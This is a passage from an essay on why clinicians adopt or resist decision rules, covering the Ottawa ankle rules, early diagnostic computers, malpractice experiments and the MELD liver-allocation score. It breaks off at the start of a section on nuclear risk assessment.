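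The useful figure for an individual patient is the negative likelihood ratio, which is the share of fracture patients whom the rule wrongly clears divided by the share of other patients whom it rightly clears. For the ankle, it was 0.08. If 15% of patients have a fracture, the odds before the examination are 15 to 85, or 0.176. Multiplying by 0.08 gives odds of 0.014, so a patient whom the rule clears has about a 1.4% chance of a fracture.

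Gomes, Chau and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures*, found a lower sensitivity of 91% in 15 studies of adults and attributed the drop to three papers. Their figure may be too low, because they report that the rules caught 59% of fractures in a Dutch study, while Morgenstern (2023), in *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine*, reports 89% for the same study.

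Doctors who learned the rules ordered fewer X-rays. The first trial, *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994), compared a university hospital that used them with a community hospital that did not. Ankle X-rays fell by 28% at the university hospital and rose by 2% at the community hospital, and the rules identified all 74 ankle fractures. In *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography* (1995), Stiell, Wells and colleagues taught the rules to more than 200 doctors at eight Canadian hospitals, using a one-hour lecture, pocket cards and posters. The share of patients who had an ankle X-ray fell from 82.8% to 60.9%. This trial had no control hospitals, but X-rays fell significantly at all eight sites.

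The researchers telephoned 1,301 patients who had gone home without an X-ray. Seven turned out to have a fracture, and doctors had applied the rules correctly to only one of the seven. All seven healed, and none of the patients sued.

Doctors made the final decision throughout. They ordered X-rays that the rules didn't call for in about 5% of cases, and such X-rays found six fractures, mostly in badly swollen ankles. When swelling makes it impossible to feel the bone, the doctor can tell that the rules' test has failed, so overriding the rules comes close to meeting Meehl's standard for a justified exception.

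Stiell and colleagues credit the rules' success to careful testing, ease of use and high sensitivity. They also suggest that busy doctors find "X-ray or no X-ray" easier to use than a probability. The rules also saved time, since patients without a fracture spent 54 minutes in the department if they had no X-ray and 87 minutes if they had one.

Lectures did not always reduce X-ray use, however. Trainers later gave one-hour sessions to staff from 63 Ontario hospitals, who praised both the sessions and the rules. At the ten hospitals where researchers measured the effect, the share of patients having X-rays rose from 73% to 78%, which could have been chance. The share fell from 75% to 65% at five hospitals that had declined the sessions because they were already introducing the rules themselves. Bessen's *A multifaceted strategy for implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* describes two Australian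 hospitals that added special request forms, reminders and audits because staff applied the rules unevenly. Asking staff to give a reason for an X-ray on a form moves an advisory rule towards a presumptive one.

### A cut-off that doctors will accept

The designers of the ankle rules set the cut-off to avoid missed fractures, accepting many unnecessary X-rays as a result. Bachmann and colleagues point out that this may not be the most economical choice. They imagine a version with 92% sensitivity and 85% specificity that gives the best value for money, but that doctors refuse to use because it misses too many fractures.

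Among 1,000 patients, 150 of whom have a fracture, the imaginary version would send about 266 for X-rays and miss 12 fractures. A version more like the real one, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 35%, would send about 700 and miss three. Each extra fracture it caught would require about 48 more X-rays. A health insurer might prefer the first version, but it would save no money if doctors ignored it.

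Bachmann and colleagues therefore suggest finding out what miss rate doctors will tolerate and designing the rule around that. Some doctors will tolerate no misses, although neither a rule nor a doctor can guarantee that. In a 1998 survey of Canadian emergency physicians about a rule for head scans, 52% would accept only a rule that caught every case, according to *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries* (Kharel, Zadro and colleagues, 2023).

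### Why Canada and the United States differ

Ian Graham, Stiell and colleagues surveyed emergency physicians in five countries and published the results in 2001. Kharel and colleagues collected the figures in the table, and those for Canada are the middle values of three studies. The last column shows use divided by awareness.

| Country | Had heard of the ankle rules | Used them always or most of the time | Use among those who had heard of them |
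|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 99% | 82% | 83% |
| United Kingdom | 91% | 73% | 80% |
| France | 69% | 31% | 45% |
| Spain | 21% | 9% | 43% |
| United States | 96% | 31% | 32% |

Low awareness explains much of the result in Spain but almost none of it in the United States. Nearly every American doctor in the survey knew the rules, but two thirds did not use them regularly.

Fear of lawsuits may help explain why some doctors resist decision rules. *The Ottawa Knee Rule* (Beutel, Trehan and colleagues, 2012) reports that American doctors in the five-country survey were the most likely to agree that decision rules increase the chance of being sued. Canadian doctors have less reason to fear lawsuits because Canada's Supreme Court capped damages for pain and suffering in 1978, the losing side usually pays part of the winner's costs, and judges rather than juries decide most malpractice cases.

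But American doctors were also the most likely to call the rules oversimplified and a challenge to a doctor's authority, so professional status may have mattered too. Financial incentives may also have made the rules less attractive in the United States, since an American hospital could usually bill for each X-ray, while a Canadian hospital paid for X-rays out of a fixed annual budget.

Canadian doctors also had the advantage that the ankle rules were developed in Canada and taught by colleagues. That can't fully explain their use of the rules, because British doctors used them almost as much. It may explain more about the use of a Canadian rule for head scans, which 57% of Canadian doctors said they used regularly, compared with 21% in Britain and 12% in the United States.

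The liability explanation does not fit France and Spain well. Both have public health insurance and fewer malpractice suits than the United States, yet fewer than half of the doctors there who knew the rules used them regularly. The rules did work on French patients. When researchers taught them at Paris teaching hospitals, the share of patients sent for X-rays fell from 98% to 79%, and it was 83% afterwards.

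The survey can't separate the effect of lawsuits from the effect of payment, since Canada and Britain differ from the United States in both. Its figures are also self-reported. In another survey, 89.6% of clinicians said they used the ankle rules always or most of the time, but only 30.9% could correctly identify the rules' components. Some of the reported use is probably a general habit of pressing on the bone and watching the patient walk.

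### Two aids that lapsed

The surgeon Tim de Dombal began testing a computer system for diagnosing acute abdominal pain in Leeds, England, in the early 1970s. A doctor filled in a form about the patient's symptoms and examination, and the computer compared the answers with records of earlier patients. It then gave a probability for each of seven diagnoses, including appendicitis and "non-specific" pain that clears up without treatment.

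The method was Bayes' theorem, with the simplifying assumption that symptoms are independent of one another once the disease is known. For a disease *D* and symptoms *s*₁ to *s*ₙ,

probability of *D* given the symptoms ∝ *P*(*D*) × *P*(*s*₁ | *D*) × … × *P*(*s*ₙ | *D*)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of patients have appendicitis and 70% have non-specific pain. Pain in the lower right of the abdomen occurs in 70% of the first group and 30% of the second, and loss of appetite occurs in 80% and 50%. For a patient with both symptoms, multiplying each group's share of patients by its two symptom rates gives 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.168 for appendicitis and 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.105 for non-specific pain. Dividing the first product by the sum of the two gives a 62% chance of appendicitis.

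De Dombal and colleagues reported in 1972 that the computer diagnosed 91.8% of 304 cases correctly, while the most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6%. The surgeons also improved during the trial. The team reported in 1974 that the share of inflamed appendices that burst before surgery had fallen from 36% to 4%. After the trial ended, results slipped back towards their old level.

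A much larger study followed in 1986, with 16,737 patients at eight centres. The accuracy of doctors' first diagnoses rose from 45.6% to 65.3% after the centres introduced the system, and the rate of burst appendices halved. Even so, the system did not become routine in British emergency care.

Resistance from surgeons is only one possible reason why more hospitals did not adopt the Leeds system. Someone had to fill in the form and run the computer for every patient, including those with an obvious diagnosis. The surgeons' own diagnoses also improved, which suggests that part of the benefit came from the structured form and regular feedback, and a hospital could have those without the computer. The system's probabilities also depended on local records, and it did less well when Danish doctors tried it in Copenhagen.

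The heart-attack predictive instrument took much less work to use. Michael Pozen and colleagues built it from data on 2,801 patients at six New England hospitals and published their trial in 1984. About half of the Americans admitted to coronary care units with a suspected heart problem did not have an acute one. A doctor entered a few facts about the patient's symptoms, history and electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) into a programmable pocket calculator, which gave the probability of acute heart disease in 20 seconds.

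The trial covered 2,320 patients. When doctors saw the probability, they admitted 30% fewer patients without acute heart disease to coronary care and did not miss more patients who had it. Pozen's team estimated that general use could prevent more than 250,000 admissions a year.

In 1987 two other researchers, Corey and Merenstein, reported that use of the instrument fell to 2.8% after a study of it ended and doctors could choose whether to use it. The calculation took 20 seconds and the doctors had just spent months with the instrument, so lack of time or familiarity can hardly explain the drop.

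The collapse may have been less bad for patients than it looks. Lee Green and David Mehr studied the instrument at a Michigan hospital and reported in 1997 that doctors' decisions improved, then stayed better after the researchers took it away. The doctors seem to have learned which facts mattered. The surgeons in Leeds apparently did not keep what they had learned, so we can't judge from usage figures alone whether a lapsed rule was wasted.

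Both of these aids gave a probability and left the doctor to decide what to do with it. The ankle rules gave an answer, and a doctor could apply them from memory, without a machine. They also made the doctor's shift easier, while the benefits of the other two went mostly to patients and to whoever paid for hospital beds.

### The reasons clinicians give

Lack of time comes up in almost every study. Brown, Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues surveyed family doctors and trainees in north-west England for *Understanding clinical prediction models as 'innovations'* (2016). Respondents ranked lack of time as the main barrier to using prediction models, followed closely by models that did not suit some patients and models that were not built into the electronic record. Only 14% of the doctors contacted replied, and most of those had qualified within the previous five years.

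Hardly any of the 138 respondents chose "undermine my professionalism" as a barrier. It scored 4 points, compared with 163 for lack of time. This is evidence against the status explanation, although doctors may not like to admit such a motive. Of the respondents, 65% believed that family doctors could regularly outperform a model, and doctors who think their judgement is better have a reason not to use a model even if they don't feel threatened by it.

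In focus groups, doctors described using models selectively. They usually passed a score on to a hospital specialist when it supported their referral, and often kept it to themselves when it did not. They worried that the specialist would use a low score to turn the patient away.

For *Barriers to the Use of Clinical Decision Support*, Richardson (2021) interviewed 12 emergency clinicians in New York about a tool for suspected blood clots in the lung. The tool calculated the Wells score before a doctor could order a scan and allowed only a blood test for low-risk patients, but the doctor could dismiss the tool at any time. Some saw no need for it because they had, as one put it, "done the scoring in my head". Richardson doubts that anyone can do this reliably, because the Wells score has seven items with different weights.

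Fear of missing a clot was another major theme. One clinician suggested that, given hospital reviews and the legal situation, the risk threshold for ordering a scan should be 0%. Few mentioned harm to the patient, because they thought the clots they missed would mostly be minor. The clinicians worried about an internal review or a lawsuit, although only one of the 12 knew of an emergency clinician who had been sued over a missed clot. Knowing that the Wells score reduces scans without causing more missed clots did not reassure them.

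Patients add to the pressure. Beutel and colleagues asked 47 emergency physicians at three hospitals in Rhode Island why they X-rayed knees when a similar rule from Ottawa advised against it. The physicians most often cited patients' expectations and satisfaction. The researchers also checked the records of 260 patients. Staff had followed the rule in 63% of cases, ordering 61 X-rays that it did not call for and omitting 35 that it did. Neither fear of a missed fracture nor pressure from patients easily explains the omissions, which look more like ordinary inconsistency.

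Some doctors regard rules as training aids. In a 1998 survey of Canadian physicians, *Emergency physicians' attitudes toward and use of clinical decision rules for radiography*, more than 95% said they used the ankle rules, and frequent users tended to be younger and more recently qualified. Tomlinson and Willis (2019), in *What are medical students' attitudes to clinical risk-scoring tools?*, found the same idea among eight students in Leeds. The students trusted risk scores but had learned from watching experienced doctors to think that such doctors could manage without them. If using a score marks a doctor as a beginner, doctors have a reason to stop using it, however accurate it is.

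### What patients think of a doctor who uses an aid

In 2007, Hal Arkes, Victoria Shaffer and Mitchell Medow tested whether using a diagnostic aid damages a doctor's reputation. In their first two experiments, students imagined being patients with a possible ankle fracture or leg clot. They read about a doctor who used no aid, a computer aid of unstated origin, or a computer aid from a prestigious medical centre. They then rated the doctor's diagnostic ability, among other things.

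In both experiments, participants gave the doctor who used no decision aid the highest rating for ability. The same pattern appeared among 74 patients in a clinic waiting room. In the fourth experiment, 131 third- and fourth-year medical students read about a doctor who used no aid, followed one, or rejected its advice in favour of more or less aggressive treatment. They also rated the doctor who used no aid highest.

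Doctors who avoid being seen with a calculator may therefore be judging their audience correctly. The last experiment matters most for professional status because its participants were medical students, who are future colleagues and might have been expected to value the evidence behind an aid. But participants in these experiments rated written scenarios and did not know how often each doctor was right. A patient who can see that a doctor's advice has worked may care less about how the doctor reached it.

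The ankle rules avoid the problem because patients can't tell that the doctor is using a rule. They see a doctor press on the ankle and ask them to take four steps, which looks like an ordinary careful examination.

### Malpractice and the standard of care

A patient who sues for malpractice must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused harm. Most American states have traditionally defined the standard as what competent doctors in the same field customarily do, and expert witnesses tell the jury what that is. The similar English test, from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), protects a doctor who acted in a way that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. Since *Bolitho* (1997), a judge can reject that opinion if it has no logical basis.

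Under either system, a decision rule is evidence about the standard and does not replace it. A doctor who followed a widely accepted rule can still lose the case, because the patient's expert can argue that a careful doctor would have noticed something unusual.

A new rule therefore offers doctors the least legal protection when its supporters most need them to try it. If everyone else X-rays every ankle, the first doctor who stops is departing from custom. Once most doctors follow the rule, the legal risk shifts to those who ignore it. This could help to keep medical practice in the United States and Canada different, since each country's courts judge doctors by local custom. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence state courts, approved a revised summary that relies less on custom and more on reasonable care. If courts adopt it, doctors should find it easier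 to defend using a well-tested rule that is not yet common.

In the 1990s, Maine tried to remove the legal uncertainty through a project that let participating doctors use approved guidelines as a defence, including one on neck X-rays in emergency departments. Patients could not use the same guidelines against them. Doctors hardly ever raised the defence in court, and the project had little visible effect on claims or costs. Formal legal protection was apparently not enough to change doctors' habits.

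Another difficulty is that computer advice leaves a record. One family doctor told Brown and colleagues that after documenting a score "you have to be very confident and brave to ignore it", and saw this as a reason not to calculate one. Students in Tomlinson and Willis's study, however, expected scores to protect doctors who followed them.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that both are partly right. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories about a doctor whose treatment harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants blamed the doctor less for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did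 not similarly reduce blame. The researchers concluded that malpractice law is unlikely to discourage doctors from using such systems and may even encourage it.

Radiologists have more reason to worry. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, American adults judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

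| | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it and radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

Overruling a correct AI warning clearly weakened the radiologist's legal position. When the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, any benefit to the radiologist was too small to distinguish from chance. A radiologist thinking only about lawsuits would therefore see substantial risk in using the system and little protection. Participants were more lenient when the researchers told them how often the AI was wrong, so a defence lawyer would want the jury to see those figures. In a 2026 follow-up, jurors were also more lenient if the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

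All of these stories involve a patient who came to harm. In the radiology experiments, the harm always came from missing a disease, and nobody sued over a needless biopsy. Real patients seldom sue over false alarms either. A radiologist therefore has good reason to accept an AI system's findings of disease and much less reason to accept its findings that a scan is clear. An advisory system could become nearly binding whenever it reports disease. Judges use risk scores similarly when a score supports the decision that is safer for them.

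Mock jurors are only a rough guide to real juries, because they read a short description, hear no competing experts and do not deliberate. Most real claims also end without a verdict. The results are probably better evidence of the direction of the incentives than of how many cases a radiologist would lose.

### The doctors' case against rules

The objections so far concern the doctor's convenience or safety. Morgenstern, an emergency physician in Canada, argues that doctors have often adopted rules before the evidence supported them. Some used PECARN, a rule for children with head injuries, before anyone had published a validation study. Morgenstern had used a score for the risk of HIV from needle injuries and later could find no sign that its author had derived it from data.

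Rules often do worse when other researchers test them. The San Francisco Syncope Rule, for patients who have fainted, caught 96% to 98% of serious cases in its developers' studies, but closer to 90% in three outside tests and 74% in another. A doctor who ignored the rule when it first appeared would have been right to do so, even without a good reason.

Most rules have also never been tested against doctors' judgement. Morgenstern cites a review of 131 studies of decision aids in a leading emergency medicine journal. Only 15 of the studies compared the aid with doctors' judgement, and the aid was clearly better in two of those. This agrees with the review by Sanders and colleagues, in which diagnostic rules and doctors usually missed a similar share of cases.

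A rule built from factors that doctors already consider can outperform them because, as Dawes's results show, people apply their own knowledge less consistently than a formula does. Morgenstern therefore goes too far in arguing that such a rule can hardly beat doctors because it contains only part of what they know. There is also little support for the claim that the Canadian rule for head scans seems to cause harm. In a trial at 12 hospitals, scanning rose from 63% to 76% of patients where doctors learned the rule and from 68% to 74% where they did not. The difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance. The trial does show that the rule failed in its purpose of reducing scanning.

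The effect of a decision rule can depend on where it is used. At an American hospital, the PECARN rule reduced the share of children with head injuries who were scanned from 21% to 15%. At an Italian hospital, the share was 7.3% before the rule and 8.4% afterwards, a difference that could have been due to chance. A cautious rule helps doctors who order too many tests but may push others to order more. A hospital therefore needs to know its own testing rate before it adopts a rule that worked elsewhere.

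Comparing a rule with a doctor's judgement can still understate the rule's value, because doctors do not always act on their judgement. In the Dutch ankle study, junior doctors' opinions would have cleared 68% of the patients without a fracture, while the Ottawa rules cleared only 26%, so using the rules would have meant more X-rays. Yet in ordinary practice before the Canadian trials, doctors were X-raying more than four ankles in five. Many probably ordered X-rays of ankles they suspected were not broken. The rules gave them a reason for skipping the X-ray that they could defend to a patient or a court.

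## The score that allocates donor livers

American transplant doctors work under a much stricter rule than emergency doctors, and more lives depend on it. Since 2002, a score calculated from blood tests has largely determined which patient gets the first offer of a donated liver. Doctors still choose whom to put on the waiting list and whether to accept a liver for a patient, but they can't redirect it to another patient they think needs it more. When the score was introduced, just over 5,000 people a year received liver transplants and more than 2,000 died waiting, according to Snyder's *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (2010).

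The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network writes the allocation rules. Congress set it up in 1984, and its members include transplant hospitals and the local organisations that recover organs from donors. A nonprofit company, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), began running it in 1986. Weimer (2025), in *Negotiating Values*, observes that this arrangement helped legislators avoid blame from constituents who wanted more favourable rules. It also gave transplant doctors a large part in writing the rule that would bind them.

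### Priority before 2002

The network's early rules used where a patient was being treated as a proxy for how sick they were. Patients in intensive care came first, then other hospital patients, then people at home. Within each group, priority went mainly to whoever had waited longest.

By 1998 patients also needed a minimum Child-Turcotte-Pugh score, which gives 1 to 3 points for each of five signs of liver failure. Three of the signs are blood test results, but doctors score the other two, fluid in the abdomen and confusion, partly by judgment. The categories were so broad that waiting time still determined most of the order of patients on the list.

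Hospitals could game every part of this system by listing patients years before they needed a liver, overstating the fluid in the abdomen, or moving patients into intensive care. Snyder quotes reports that some "intensive care" patients at the University of Illinois spent weekends at home. One performed as a clown at a blood drive, and another was having dinner in a restaurant when a liver became available. The university eventually paid a $2 million penalty.

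### The federal transplant rule

In April 1998 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a regulation that required the transplant network to allocate organs by medical need rather than geography. At the time, a liver normally went to a patient in the area where doctors had recovered it, even if someone much sicker was waiting in the next area.

Hospitals tended to take the side that would bring them more livers. CBS News reported that most transplant centres benefited from the local system, which assured small programmes a supply of organs donated nearby. A few large centres with the sickest patients and the longest waiting lists, led by the University of Pittsburgh, lobbied for allocation by need. States that had worked hard to recruit donors objected to sending organs elsewhere, as Duda (2005) notes in *National Organ Allocation Policy*. UNOS opposed the regulation and called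 allocation a "medical decision that should be made by medical experts", according to California Healthline's *Organ Allocation*.

Congress suspended the regulation for a year and asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent scientific body, to study it. The institute's report, *Organ Procurement and Transplantation* (1999), analysed about 68,000 patient records. It found that an area's typical waiting time, the main evidence of unfairness, was a poor measure because it mostly reflected the least ill patients, who greatly outnumbered the rest. The sickest patients already had similar chances of a transplant across the country. But the report agreed with HHS that areas should share livers more widely, and recommended that the network stop using waiting time to rank less urgent patients.

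HHS then made concessions to the doctors. Its amended regulation, *Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network* (1999), reserved about half the seats on the network's board for transplant doctors and let the network design the allocation rules, provided they were based on objective medical criteria. The regulation took effect in March 2000.

A 1986 law also gave HHS a way to enforce the network's rules. Hospitals that broke them could lose their income from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans. HHS said hospitals needed this income to survive financially. The penalty applied only to rules that the health secretary had approved, and the new regulation set up a procedure for approving them.

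### How the score works

The network chose the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic had developed it from 231 patients to predict who would die within three months of a procedure that relieves pressure in the liver's veins. It uses three blood tests:

- Bilirubin is a yellow waste product that builds up when the liver can't clear it.
- The international normalised ratio (INR) measures how slowly blood clots. A normal result is about 1, and it rises when the liver makes too little clotting protein.
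- Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, as they often do in advanced liver disease.

With bilirubin and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, and ln meaning the natural logarithm, the original formula is

MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43

A hypothetical patient has a bilirubin of 4.0, an INR of 1.8 and a creatinine of 1.5. The three tests contribute 5.2, 6.6 and 3.9 points, and adding the constant 6.43 gives 22.1, which rounds to 22. Because the score uses logarithms, each doubling of bilirubin adds 2.6 points, whether from 1 to 2 or from 4 to 8.

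*Evidence-based development of liver allocation* (Merion, Sharma and colleagues, 2011) points out that the network added several limits without evidence. Bilirubin or creatinine below 1 counts as 1, which avoids negative scores. Creatinine counts as 4 if it is above 4 or if the patient has recently had dialysis, which filters the blood when the kidneys fail. The network also capped the total at 40, although patients who would have scored higher were more likely to die.

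The Mayo researchers had found that the cause of a patient's liver disease also helped predict death. The network left the cause out of the formula because it seemed too subjective and controversial, apparently accepting some loss of accuracy to have fewer disputed inputs.

Even without it, MELD predicted well. Researchers measure this with the c-statistic, roughly the chance that a patient who dies had a higher score than one who survives. Guessing by coin toss would give 0.5. For death within three months, MELD's c-statistic was between 0.80 and 0.87 in three groups of patients. MELD also predicted deaths on the waiting list better than the Child-Turcotte-Pugh score did.

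### What changed after 2002

The introduction of MELD coincided with a 12% fall in new registrations, especially among patients with low scores, and a 3.5% fall in deaths on the waiting list. Patients survived the first months after a transplant as often as before, although sicker patients were now getting more of the livers. Hospitals performed 5,368 transplants in the following year, up from 5,221. MELD probably had little to do with that increase, since changing the order of a waiting list doesn't add donors.

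Other improvements in care could explain part of the fall in deaths. The drop in registrations probably doesn't, because losing the healthiest candidates should have raised the death rate among those left.

The evidence that MELD reduced gaming is stronger. Snyder compared areas that had one transplant hospital with areas where several competed for the same livers.

| | Year before MELD | Year after |
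|---|---|---|
| Recipients in intensive care, one hospital | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Recipients in intensive care, several hospitals | 26.8% | 14.1% |
| Average MELD of those recipients, one hospital | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Average MELD of those recipients, several hospitals | 26.0 | 31.3 |

In competitive areas, the share of recipients in intensive care fell by almost half as soon as intensive care stopped giving patients priority, even though recipients as a whole were sicker after the change. Before 2002, hospitals there had evidently been putting patients in intensive care who did not need it.

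### Exception points

Discretion returned almost immediately for patients whose risk the formula missed. Someone with early liver cancer can have nearly normal blood tests and still lose the chance of a transplant if the tumour grows too large. This resembles Meehl's broken-leg case, because the formula omits the tumour but a scan can verify it.

But people can know that a formula is wrong about a patient without knowing how large the correction should be. The network gave patients with a single tumour under 2 centimetres a score of 24, and those with somewhat larger or multiple tumours a score of 29. These scores rose regularly while the patients waited. Merion and colleagues write that the numbers came from estimates of how fast tumours grow, not from data on people awaiting transplants. At one hospital, fewer than 10% of patients with the smallest tumours dropped off the list within a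 year, yet patients in this group would have ranked above the hypothetical patient with a score of 22.

George Ioannou and colleagues reported in 2008 that people with liver cancer received about 5% of transplants in the five years before MELD and 26% in the five years after. The network removed the extra points for the smallest tumours and cut the score for the next group to 22. Later it made cancer patients wait six months before receiving extra points.

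Doctors can also request exception points for rarer conditions. Regional boards of transplant professionals used to judge these requests, but a single National Liver Review Board replaced them in 2019 and standardised the criteria. It usually sets exception scores relative to the median score of recent recipients. Most cancer patients get three points below the median. For adults who need several abdominal organs, HRSA's *National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Guidance for Multivisceral Transplant Candidates* proposes six points above the median.

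Exceptions were even more common among children. Those under 12 have their own formula, and Cafarella (2022) reports in *Improving Liver Allocation* that nearly two thirds of those on the list had an exception score. Research had found that the formula understated children's risk of death by as much as 17%. So many exceptions suggest that the formula needed repair, and the network revised it in 2023.

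### Falsified data in Germany

According to *Experience Since MELD Implementation*, Germany began using MELD in December 2006, after waiting time had come to count for more than urgency in allocating livers. Blood tests are harder to manipulate than intensive care admissions, but the system still relied on hospitals to report the results honestly.

In 2012 German newspapers revealed that staff at the university hospital in Göttingen had falsified patients' data to move them up the list, including by reporting dialysis that never took place. For the hypothetical patient above, a false report of dialysis would raise the creatinine value used in the formula from 1.5 to 4 and the score from 22 to 32. The surgeon in charge had received hospital bonuses tied to the number of transplants. Auditors then examined all 24 German liver transplant programmes and reported serious violations at four.

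Prosecutors charged the surgeon with attempted manslaughter, arguing that patients pushed down the list might have died. A court acquitted him in 2015, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the verdict in 2017. Legislators had made this kind of falsification a crime in 2013, too late to apply to his case. The number of deceased organ donors fell from 1,200 in 2011 to 876 in 2013, and most observers blamed the scandal for at least part of the decline.

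Germany kept MELD and tightened the checks on hospitals, requiring someone from outside the transplant team to help verify the data. Critics could blame the people who had lied about the inputs without rejecting the formula.

### The correction for women

The formula also put women at a disadvantage. Muscles produce creatinine, and women have less muscle on average, so a woman can have a lower creatinine level than a man whose kidneys work equally well. Cafarella cites research showing that this lowered women's scores by 1 to 2.4 points. Women on the list were less likely than men to get a transplant and more likely to die or become too sick for one.

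The network had already added blood sodium to the formula in 2016. In July 2023 it adopted a further revision, MELD 3.0, which includes the patient's sex and albumin, a protein made by the liver:

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 ln(bilirubin) + 0.82(137 − sodium) − 0.24(137 − sodium) ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 ln(INR) + 11.14 ln(creatinine) + 1.85(3.5 − albumin) − 1.83(3.5 − albumin) ln(creatinine) + 6

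If the hypothetical patient has a sodium level of 137 and an albumin level of 3.5, the terms for both are zero. A man would then score 22, and a woman with the same results would score 24 after rounding. The revision also lowers the maximum creatinine value it counts from 4 to 3, so kidney failure counts for slightly less.

The committee behind the revision knew that sex was a stand-in for muscle mass, but it rejected muscle mass itself because hospitals have no objective, widely available way to measure it. Height overlapped heavily with sex and predicted deaths less consistently. Some members of the transplant community worried about albumin because a low level adds points and doctors can raise it with an infusion, so a hospital could gain by delaying the infusion. The committee kept albumin because it improved predictions.

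Overall accuracy rose only slightly, with the c-statistic going from 0.862 to 0.869, but 16.7% of women moved into a higher score band and only 0.7% into a lower one. *Update on Organ Allocation and Liver Transplantation* (Sandhu and Goldberg, 2025) reports that transplant rates for women rose in the first three months. Women still face a separate disadvantage because they are shorter on average, so many donated livers are too large for them.

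Researchers had described the problem with creatinine by 2007, about 16 years before the network corrected it. They could calculate how many points women were losing because the formula was public. Until the correction, the formula also applied the same error to every woman on the list.

### Distance and skipped patients

Six patients sued over the old local boundaries in 2018, and in February 2020 the network replaced them with circles around the donor's hospital. As of mid-2025, according to Sandhu and Goldberg, livers were offered first to patients in immediate danger, such as those with sudden liver failure, within 500 nautical miles. The next offers went to patients with scores of 37 or more, first within 150 nautical miles, then 250, then 500. The same steps followed for scores of 33 to 36, 29 to 32, 15 to 28, and below 15.

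The network decided in 2018 to replace such bands with a single score that also counts factors like distance. It began allocating lungs this way in 2023 but had not done so for livers by mid-2025.

The circles roughly doubled the number of patients and hospitals that might be offered each liver. Any hospital can decline, and the liver deteriorates while officials work down the list. To avoid wasting it, the organisation that recovered the liver may skip ahead to a hospital that is likely to accept, which in effect overrides the ranking.

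In February 2025 *The New York Times* reported that officials had skipped patients in nearly 20% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, about six times the rate of a few years earlier. The figure covers all organs, and skipping was more common for kidneys than for livers. The newspaper also found that some organisations favoured particular hospitals, and that over a five-year period more than 1,200 people died after officials skipped them near the top of a list. Some of these patients might have been too ill for the organ, or their doctors might have declined it.

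Organ recovery organisations defended skipping patients as a way to save organs that would otherwise go to waste. That is a good reason in individual cases but a weak explanation for such a large increase, especially since hospitals discarded a larger share of livers after 2020 than before. In 2024, the federal agency that oversees the network ordered it to address the practice. Officials recorded every offer, so reporters could count the overrides, as ProPublica had counted COMPAS's errors.

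### Why transplant doctors accepted the rule

MELD took only one decision away from transplant surgeons, and hospitals were already fighting over it. Status alone would have predicted at least as much resistance from these surgeons as from emergency doctors, since their professional status is at least as high. Snyder found no sign that gaming had sent livers to healthier patients in competitive areas. Rival hospitals seem to have put their own sickest patients in intensive care, so their efforts largely cancelled out. Each hospital could do better by cheating, but all of them would have been better off if nobody cheated, a problem that a binding rule solves and an advisory one doesn't.

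The shortage of livers made the conflict visible. A liver given to one patient is lost to the next person on the list, who also has a doctor acting for them, whereas an unnecessary ankle X-ray costs money but takes nothing from an identifiable patient.

Outside pressure probably explains the timing of the score's adoption. Doctors had begun to standardise their criteria at a conference in 1996, before the federal regulation, but waiting time remained decisive until HHS demanded objective criteria. Writing their own formula also let doctors keep the government from writing one. This fits Porter's account of officials who turn to numbers when they are distrusted. The idea that institutions adopt formulas to save work fits poorly, since doctors must still examine every candidate.

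The rule also needed inputs that rivals could trust. Priority for a heart has depended partly on the treatments a doctor chooses, such as a device that helps the heart pump. In a 2018 ethics paper, UNOS discussed reports that doctors were escalating treatment without medical need to move patients up the list. Many doctors justified this as acting in their patient's interest. The blood tests used in the liver score leave less room for this, although the German case shows that they still need auditing.

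MELD was also easier to accept because it hardly changed each hospital's supply of livers. In the year before MELD took effect, about 74% of livers stayed in the area where doctors had recovered them, and the share sent elsewhere rose by only about 1.5% afterwards. Redrawing the boundaries of these areas would move livers, and the income from transplanting them, from some hospitals to others, and hospitals resisted that for another 18 years.

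## Numerical safety goals for nuclear power

The rules for parole, loans and liver allocation all came from records of past outcomes, but nuclear regulators wanted a number for the risk of an accident that had hardly ever happened. By 1975, commercial water-cooled reactors in the United States had run for a combined total of about 200 years without melting any fuel. That record was too short to rule out much. If each reactor had had a 1 in 100 chance of a meltdown every year, there would still have been a 13% chance of seeing none.

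The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, adopted numerical safety goals in 1986 but did not make them a condition for getting a licence.

### How to estimate an accident nobody has seen

Probabilistic risk assessment breaks a rare accident into more common failures and multiplies their probabilities. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) did this with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree traces the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could make one of those systems fail.

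Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation. Emergency cooling fails after 1 burst in 100, and the core then melts. The containment building, a thick shell around the reactor, fails to hold in the radioactive material after 1 meltdown in 10.

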